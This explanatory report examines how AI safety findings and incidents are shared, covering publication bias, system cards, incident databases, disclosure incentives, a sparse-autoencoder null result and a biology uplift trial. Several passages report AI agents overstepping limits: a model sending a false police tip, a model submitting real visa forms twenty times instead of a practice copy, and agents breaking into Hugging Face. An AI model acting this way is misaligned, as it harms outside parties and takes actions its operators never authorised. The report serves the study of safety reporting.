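# How AI safety successes and failures are shared: publication, publicly funded research and industry research

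## What counts as sharing a safety success or failure?

AI safety is the work of preventing and reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems throughout their training and use. Researchers develop ways of training models to behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that limit what a model can do or what people can do with it. Many work for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others work at universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies.

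Each of these groups sees only part of what happens. A company knows how its own model behaved in testing but usually not what went wrong at a rival. An outside researcher can study a released model but rarely one still in training. The field's knowledge therefore depends on what people choose or are required to tell each other. Aviation is the usual comparison, because airlines and regulators have long collected and studied records of accidents and close calls. Sean McGregor had aviation in mind in 2018 when he began the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. He expected companies and governments to collect and share their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as he hoped.

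### Four kinds of information

A safety success is evidence that a method, test or safeguard reduced a specified risk from an AI system. The claim "our model is safe" does not qualify, because it lacks both a specified risk and evidence. Safety failures are a broader category, covering safeguards or methods that did not work and AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm.

The simplest thing to share is a method that worked. In a hypothetical example, a developer puts a filter in front of a model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and testers then get harmful answers on 5 of 100 attempts, down from 40. The filter counts as a success only for that risk and against those testers.

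A report that a method did not work can be just as useful to the next team as a report of a success, since it saves them the attempt. Automated monitoring is a partial example. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, which matters to anyone planning to rely on monitors alone. Findings that a method did not work are often null results, meaning that the study found no effect distinguishable from chance. If authors and journals publish positive results more often than null or negative ones, which researchers call publication bias, readers get a distorted picture.

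An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety limit. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected this only in late September and that the department heard about it in early October.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Another of Anthropic's disclosures comes close to being one. Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site instead. It did this 20 times over May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. The episode would have been a clear near miss if a monitor had stopped the model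 after it found the live site and before it submitted anything. Because the model broke a safety limit, the episode is an incident, even though nobody seems to have been harmed.

Others would classify it differently. In October 2026 three US agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like that. *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for potentially harmful ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as incidents. The same 20 forms are therefore an incident, a hazard or a near miss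 depending on the definition, and nobody can safely compare different bodies' counts of "AI incidents".

Whether harmless incidents count as safety failures affects how much people can learn. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents led to no harm and fewer than 1% led to major harm. They say only that AI may be similar. If it is, a rule that covers only harmful events would leave out most of the incidents people could learn from.

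Failures are also easier to establish than successes. One bad event proves that a system can fail, whereas a success is a claim that something will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, and that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a general-purpose system might encounter. A model may also behave well because it is being tested. A claimed success therefore needs more checking than a reported failure, and companies are more willing to publish successes.

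### The channels

Findings travel by several routes, which differ a good deal in who can stop them and who looks at them first.

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to other specialists, who judge it before the editors accept it. Reviewers do not normally rerun the experiments. A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, peer review. Papers are often posted as preprints first and peer reviewed later. Wei and Heim posted their study of incident reporting as a preprint on 8 November 2025. Four anonymous reviewers read it for AAAI, a large AI conference, which published it in its 2026 proceedings. RAND, the US research organisation where Wei and Heim had finished the work, also posted it on its website in April 2026.

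A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the company usually issues when it releases the model. The company has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the outcome that could influence what it studies, finds or reports, because it also wants to sell the model it tests. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent verification (a check by people who neither made the claim nor depend on those who did), but it does not make a result false.

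Governments also pay for safety research. Some of it is foundational, producing basic methods and knowledge that many users can build on and that aren't tied to one product. In the United States, agencies can also use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run under long-term government sponsorship.

| Channel | Who writes | Who can block publication | Who reads | Check before release |
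|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | Researchers at universities, companies and institutes | The authors' employer; editors, but only for their own venue | Mostly other researchers | Yes, by reviewers |
| Preprints | The same people | The authors' employer | Researchers, some journalists and policy staff | Light screening at most |
| Forum and laboratory blog posts | Individual researchers; company teams | The employer; forum moderators | Safety researchers and interested outsiders | Rarely from outside; readers comment afterwards |
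| System cards | The developer | The developer, within the limits of disclosure laws | Researchers, journalists, customers, officials | By the company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Incident databases | Editors and volunteers, largely from press reports | The editors | Researchers, journalists, standards bodies | Editors filter submissions |
| Reports to regulators | The developer | The developer, when it judges whether an event is reportable; the state, by keeping the report secret | Officials | None before filing; officials may follow up |
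| Government institutes and contract researchers | Their own staff | The institute, its sponsor, sometimes the developer that gave access | Officials, researchers, sometimes the public | Usually internal review |
| The press | Journalists | Editors and their lawyers | The general public | By editors, to varying depth |
| Whistleblowers | Current or former employees | Nobody outright, though an employer can threaten jobs or lawsuits | Regulators and journalists, then perhaps the public | None, unless a journalist or official does it |

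In much of the table, whoever can block publication also has the most to lose from it. Legislators in California and New York have begun to change this, but some of the most sensitive information still goes only to officials. California requires frontier developers to post transparency reports online and to notify the state of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and it protects employees who report serious risks, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The largest developers must also send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article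 on a small news site.

Many other incidents never have to be reported. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, traces public knowledge of that year's incidents to independent researchers, the AI firms themselves, the companies that the agents breached, and government evaluators, but does not list mandatory reports as a source.

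### Who pays for disclosure, and who gains

Safety information is what economists call a public good. One company's use of it does not reduce what is available to others, and once it is released, nobody can stop others from using it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays to produce them gets only part of the benefit.

A company that discloses a safety failure risks legal, reputational and competitive harm. Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records in court, and McGregor argues that a candid account of what went wrong is what their lawyers would like to find. He points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 further lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Disclosure can also draw public criticism. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police criticised the company for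 taking about two months to detect and report it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers that hold back a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. A developer that publicises a broken safeguard also gives those rivals a sales argument.

Most of the benefits of sharing a safety success or failure go to people other than those who share it. Rivals can avoid the same mistake. Regulators and insurers can estimate danger better; *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk models that analysts can refine as data on real incidents come in. People who might have been harmed in the next accident avoid it without ever knowing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the resulting free-rider problem for safety investment in general, where each actor benefits from what others spend and prefers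 that others bear the costs.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, have each found a different safety failure and must decide whether to disclose it. When a company discloses, it loses 3 points, the other company gains 4 and the public gains 5.

| Invented payoffs | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A +1, B +1, public +10 | A −3, B +4, public +5 |
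| A stays silent | A +4, B −3, public +5 | A 0, B 0, public 0 |

If B discloses, A gets 4 points by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by disclosing. A therefore does 3 points better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each company counts only its own points and not the public's 10, so both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed.

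Reducing the cost of disclosure is not enough to change this. If legal protection cuts the cost from 3 to 1, a company is still better off by 1 if it stays silent. Companies need to gain something from disclosing or lose something by staying silent. A reliably enforced fine of more than 3 for silence would be enough. The risk of exposure could also be enough. If a hidden failure costs a company 10 when outsiders discover it, disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery passes 30% (3 divided by 10). A company might also benefit from its rival's good behaviour, since a disaster at one developer could ruin the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers this possibility but still predicts that purely self-interested firms will take too little care, because each can push most of the cost of an accident onto its competitors. It also mentions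 antitrust law as an obstacle for competitors that want to cooperate.

Experience in transport fits the point about making disclosure easy. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies took part.

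AI companies in the United States face little legal risk if they stay silent. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September 2026 explainer, found no broad federal duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Companies disclose some of it anyway, as when Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. The two-company example leaves out repeated dealings, a reputation for candour and staff who might talk, any of which can change whether a company discloses. It also covers only failures. Disclosing a success may well be a net benefit to the company, since good news about safety attracts customers and recruits, so we should expect companies to share successes much more readily than failures.

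Given these incentives, McGregor sensibly advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make the company's own products safer, but it would do little for the safety of anyone else's.

### Reach and credibility

A finding's reach is how many people it gets to, who they are, and whether they use it. Its credibility is how far it deserves to be believed, and trust is how far people actually believe it. Credibility depends largely on who paid for the work, who had access to the system, who could check the result and who could have stopped its publication, and these factors have little to do with the size of the audience.

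For practical reasons, a report's reach often doesn't match the strength of its evidence. Checking takes time, and the people with the best access to a system usually work under confidentiality. An incident report to New York State may rest on complete internal logs, but only officials will see it. A news story can reach a far larger audience in a day on the word of a reporter who has never had access to the model. When the radio station WDBO carried a story on Anthropic's findings about misuse of its Claude models, listeners heard the company's own account, which no outsider could easily reproduce. The story also included two facts useful for judging that account: Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one of its researchers had just announced his resignation because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

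Peer-reviewed work, by contrast, tends to reach fewer people but be more credible, though how much more is open to question. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the part of safety research concerned with keeping a model's goals and behaviour acceptable to people, and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie calculates that the true share of alignment papers citing any of these could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified the papers alone, while proposing a code of practice that would require such checks.

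## How is safety research published, and do failed attempts appear?

A researcher with a new AI safety result can share it with other specialists within days, but peer review takes months. Many results never go to peer review, and researchers have the least reason to submit the ones that failed.

### From experiment to conference

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that a popular tool for studying what goes on inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, did not consistently beat simpler methods. Its authors posted it as a preprint on 23 February 2025. They also wrote a shorter account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, where they could say more freely what they now thought of the whole line of research. ICML, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted the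 paper for its meeting that July, about five months after the preprint made the result public.

Preprints and forum posts usually reach readers before anyone outside the project has checked them thoroughly. Workshops, small specialist meetings attached to a conference, usually review papers more lightly than the conference itself and welcome unfinished work. The main conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, are more selective and accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

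Conference review is also under strain. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, puts submissions to ICLR at roughly 7,000 in 2024 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but even a much lower figure would mean that some authors received reviews written entirely by AI.

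Some findings are published only as forum posts. Conmy and Nanda contributed to a series of short write-ups from Google DeepMind that the team said "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". They tried to use the same interpretability tool to steer a model's behaviour, with a clear improvement for anger and mixed results for weddings. Mixed results like these are hard to turn into a conference paper. A forum post takes much less work and needs no reviewer's approval, so forums suit failed and partly failed attempts.

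### Two counts of conference papers

Two research groups have used language models to measure how much safety research the conferences accept. One group covered the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. It used a model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The group published the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can dispute individual labels.

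*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covered more venues over fewer years, with 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model first screened titles and abstracts, keeping any paper that might be about safety or ethics. A second pass with more detailed instructions removed papers in which safety was only a side note, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Silva tested the labels by running another developer's model on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the screening stage and 85% at the second stage, though much of the latter agreement could have arisen by chance.

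| Year | Safety share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety share at Silva's ten venues |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% (9 papers) | not counted |
| 2020 | 0.7% (26) | 0.5% (34) |
| 2023 | 1.5% (101) | 1.5% (160) |
| 2024 | 4.2% (370) | 4.0% (580) |
| 2025 | 6.1% (744) | 6.4% (1,282) |
| 2026 | 8.3% (999), without NeurIPS | not counted |

The latest figures, 8.3% and 6.4%, differ mainly because they are for different years. For 2025 the two shares are almost the same, but this may be partly luck. Silva's share was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher before the second pass, so differences in venues and in strictness may have cancelled out. Both groups also used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes. Their agreement is good evidence that safety research has grown quickly, but weaker evidence that they defined it correctly.

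The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how it is defined. Silva counted work on aligning and interpreting highly capable systems and on protecting against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller also included the general reliability and robustness of machine learning. The screening model classified as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety and that also appeared in Silva's newer data.

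Silva chose the narrow definition because frontier developers use it in their own safety policies, and wanted to show what it leaves out. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly a result of the definition, which puts most research on social bias in the ethics class. But the papers' own wording reflects the same division. Several show that toxicity filters and similar safeguards harm speakers of African American English. That is a safety failure on any ordinary reading, but the papers describe it as a matter of bias or fairness, so someone who searched only the safety literature would miss it.

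The first group also searched the full texts of its roughly 2,300 papers for a list of known safety organisations and funders, and confirmed a link to at least one of them in about 600. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Company researchers often join papers that somebody else leads, so the companies rank higher if the count includes every paper with at least one of their researchers as an author: 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

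Authors acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, in 120 papers, from the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and from the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts omit unacknowledged funding, and companies that pay their own staff rarely appear as funders, so the counts cannot be used to compare philanthropic with corporate spending. They are also minimums, because the group estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Most of the growth now comes from papers with no identified link to the listed organisations or funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 whose text the group could retrieve for 2026.

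Both counts omit workshop papers, preprints that never reached a conference, institute reports and blog posts, which together make up a large part of safety research. Silva also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many new safety tests probably appear. As a result, some subjects are barely represented, such as biological risk, which accounts for three papers in the first count and one in Silva's even though it is one of the dangers that governments and developers discuss most. Neither group recorded whether a paper's result was positive or negative, so the counts cannot show how many failed attempts get published.

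### How missing failures distort the record

An example with invented numbers shows why unpublished failures matter. Researchers propose 100 new safeguards, of which 10 work, and test each one once. A safeguard that works has an 80% chance of passing (the test's power), and one that doesn't work has a 5% chance (the false-positive rate).

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 safeguards that work | 8 | 2 |
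| 90 safeguards that do not | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| All 100 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

If researchers publish only successes, readers see 12.5 positive results on average, of which 4.5 (36%) are false. If researchers also published the 87.5 failures, readers would see that most proposed safeguards fail, which they need to know to be suspicious of any single success. The share of positive results that are false would still be 36%.

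Repeating the tests filters out most false successes. If an independent team retests the 12.5 apparent successes, 6.4 of the 8 real ones pass and about 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones do, so the false share drops from 36% to about 3%. But 1.6 safeguards that work fail the second test and may be abandoned.

Publication bias does the most damage when several teams unknowingly test the same idea. If five teams test a useless safeguard, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one gets a false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one team gets a false success and publishes it while the other four leave their failures unpublished, a reader who knows that one in ten proposed safeguards works would give this one a 64% chance of working. With all five results, the chance is below 1%, because a safeguard that works would almost never fail four tests out of five.

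Real machine learning experiments are messier than this, and many use no significance test. A researcher can also get a false success by comparing a new method with a weak alternative. Lee cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to equations describing fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison.

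Other fields have measured how many results go unpublished. In a study of social-science experiments funded by the US government, Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of their null results. Chauhan (2026) reports in *Dead Science Walking* that, in the same study, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Chauhan also proposes a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that a field's literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology the gap is 0.56, since papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful and only 36% of a sample of studies replicated. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan says these figures are rough, and they reflect more than publication bias, since a study can also fail to replicate because it was badly designed.

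Chauhan gives no estimate for AI safety, and nobody appears to have measured publication bias in the field directly. Measuring it would require a list of the experiments researchers started, including those they dropped, and no such list exists for AI safety. The available evidence is testimony, such as the remark in the preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on "surprisingly few negative results" about a tool that many groups were using. AI safety probably shares the bias found in so many other fields, but its size is unknown.

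### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known published failure in the field concerns the same tool, the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept a person could recognise, so they could tell, for example, when the concept of deception was active in a model.

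Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in the method. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether it helped with a practical task, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labelled examples.

They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which used disguises absent from the training data. Some harmful requests contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty sentence in capital letters. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on these new prompts because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be harder to fool with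 superficial changes.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. With about 20 entries it did well on familiar kinds of prompt and clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

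The autoencoders were still useful for finding flaws in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team fixed before making the comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that the fixes slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the difference in punctuation. They also think they could have found the flaws without autoencoders, given more time.

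The result led the team to stop prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and turn to other ways of studying models. The team also suggested that the field as a whole had over-invested in the method. The experiment alone would not have been enough to prompt this, but other groups had found around the same time that sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models and steering them, and the clear successes were few and mostly in narrow settings. The team still expected the method to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

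Smith and colleagues published all this as a forum post because they thought it a poor fit for a paper, and the comments served as a kind of peer review. Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, argued that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He wrote that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, so the failure was evidence against interpretability in general more than against this tool. One of the team replied that a tool justified on practical grounds ought to work on a practical task, and that such a wide gap suggested the tool had not found the right concepts. Marks has a point about the experiment taken alone, but the decision to move on is easier to defend because it rested on several failures and a shortage of successes.

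Another commenter said his team found in 2023 that linear probes often pick up accidental patterns in the data, and that the directions they find are no use for controlling a model. This negative result appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and he now thought it should have had its own paper.

Main conferences accept some negative results. ICML took *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and ICLR 2026 published *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The second paper applied sparse autoencoders to untrained models, whose internal settings were random, and in many cases got quality scores similar to those for trained models. Both papers are about a method that was already famous. Reviewers would be much less likely to accept a failed attempt at an unknown idea.

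### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The other prominent null result is about what people can do with AI. Language models had begun to beat experts on written tests of biology, and many specialists worried that the models could help a novice make a virus. There was little evidence from real laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with only ten participants.

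*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 76 participants internet access and the other 77 internet access plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

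Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. Chance could easily explain the difference.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues disclose that they chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished.

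The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Tests on computers have had more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI access gave novices a substantial advantage over internet access on eight sets of biology problems. However, knowing what to do is a different skill from doing it at a laboratory bench, and people in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

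The result changed some expert opinion slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict it. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the risk that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

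The trial also gave the next study a baseline. Experts had disagreed about how much a novice could do unaided, and the internet group's results provide a first answer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the lessons that one of the trial's authors drew from it. He wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use. He worked on the trial, so he is not a neutral judge of its value, but the timing problem is real. The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the preprint is dated 18 February 2026, so readers learned about models from the previous summer.

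The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, and it tested some of the Forum members' models. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. A result suggesting modest risk suits the industry, so it matters that the main measure was on the public record before anyone had data.

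### Getting more failures into print

Hong and colleagues' trial shows the value of preregistration, the practice of publicly recording what a study will test before running it. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, with 79.7% succeeding compared with 62.5% in the other group. Without a registered main measure, researchers who wanted a positive finding could have emphasized this difference and left out the null result.

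Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. NeurIPS hosted workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference. Researchers in other fields who have tried preregistration generally recommend it, although they also report more stress and longer projects. Preregistration suits trials with human participants better than most machine-learning research, because a researcher who can run an experiment overnight can easily register it after running it without anyone knowing.

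Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the question and the method and agrees to publish whatever the result. Lee cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Even so, it is the most impressive figure in favour of any of these remedies. The format also removes the incentive to find a positive result, since a null result no longer prevents publication. In AI safety, however, a method may be out of date by the time reviewers have approved a plan to test it.

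Workshops for negative results are easier to organise. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, whose own paper appeared at a workshop, praise a NeurIPS workshop that invited researchers to debunk common beliefs about deep learning, and they want more funding for such events. But a workshop paper usually helps a researcher's career less than a conference paper. Lee doubts that much will change until hiring and promotion committees give credit for published failures.

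A reasonable objection to publishing failed attempts is that most of them teach nobody anything. A training run can fail because of a bug, a bad setting or a lack of patience, and thousands of such reports would bury the useful ones. Lee wants more failures published, but agrees that not all of them should be. He thinks sound experiments that found no effect are nearly always worth publishing, while attempts that failed because the method was flawed are worth publishing only if others are likely to make the same mistake. Many cases fall between these two.

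The objection holds for full papers but is less convincing against short records. In the example of the five teams, each failed test is weak evidence by itself, since one in five tests of a safeguard that works will also fail. The four failures overturn the published success only if someone can count them, and a few lines from each team on what it tried, how, and with what result would be enough for that. Lee adds that language models can now search far more of these records than any person could read, though he has not tested whether they would use them well.

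Filtering by Lee's categories would also be risky. He lists too small a sample as a flaw in method, and by that standard the laboratory trial was partly a failed experiment. But it gave biosecurity experts their first solid figure for what novices can do unaided.

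## How are failures in deployed systems recorded and reported?

When an AI system fails in use, the first to find out are usually its users, the people it harms or the company that runs it. Unlike researchers, who can write up their own failed experiments, few of them will write a paper about it. Most of the public record comes from volunteers who collect news stories. A few recent laws also require companies to report the most serious events to officials, who mostly keep the reports confidential.

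### The aviation model

American aviation handles close calls and accidents separately. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report close calls confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For example, a pilot who misheard an instruction and climbed to the wrong altitude can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA then looks for hazards that others should know about. Reporting can protect the pilot from punishment, but not for crimes or accidents.

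Wei and Heim attribute the scheme's success partly to this limited immunity and partly to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. A voluntary scheme needs this trust because nobody can force pilots to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

Operators must report every significant accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena records and witnesses. Flight recorders also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The Board then publishes its findings on the cause. Dixon and Frase (2024) note in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the Board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Wei and Heim think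 the lack of regulatory power helps, because companies work more readily with a body that cannot fine them. Companies that take part in an investigation also get access to information about the accident. US law keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

In the United States, no neutral agency collects confidential reports of near misses from AI engineers, and no national board can investigate an AI accident, demand the logs and publish the cause. Neither California nor New York offers immunity to a company that reports an incident. State officials can still investigate under their general powers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in. But because an attorney general may be preparing a case against the company, its lawyers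 will answer with that in mind.

The flight recorder is the easiest part to copy, since a developer can log every step an AI agent takes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish these logs, including what engineers asked the agents to do.

It is unclear whether a voluntary scheme would work for AI. When the railways copied the aviation scheme, few companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see further obstacles in AI. Developers compete hard and already resist sharing details of their models and training data. General-purpose AI can cause harm in many industries at once, so a scheme would have to deal with far more parties than the FAA does. The FAA runs another of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. The agency's friendly relations with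 airlines could also be a bad model for AI, where people already worry that companies will capture their regulators. A neutral host like NASA would reduce the risk of capture but would do little about competition.

### From a news story to a database entry

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, depends on the press. Suppose a local newspaper reports that police arrested an innocent man because of a facial recognition system, a kind of case that the AI Incident Database gives as an example of an incident. The article then passes through these steps:

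1. Anyone can submit the article on the website. The database encourages people to submit even when they are unsure whether an event qualifies.
2. The submission waits in a queue until an editor reads it.
3. The editor decides whether the article describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system.
4. The editor checks whether the database already covers the same arrest. If it does, the article joins the existing entry, and otherwise the arrest gets a new one.
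5. Editors and outside researchers label the incident, for instance by the type of harm, using classification schemes such as one from CSET.

Grouping articles by event stops a heavily covered story from looking like many failures. According to Dixon and Frase, the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five reports per incident.

Editors judge whether an article is relevant, but they have no access to the system and cannot establish that it caused the harm. An entry is therefore evidence that somebody made a credible public allegation. Entries also rarely include the details an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. For example, a news story about a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition may not give the quality of the photograph or how close a match the police required.

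The database also depends on very few people. It lists two editors who handle submissions, Daniel Atherton and McGregor. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, while anonymous submitters together have contributed 156 and the next named person 93. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what Atherton notices and has time to enter, and with only two editors, he presumably rules on many of his own submissions. Outside groups, including researchers at CSET and the University of California, Irvine, have collected many more incidents that nobody has yet added.

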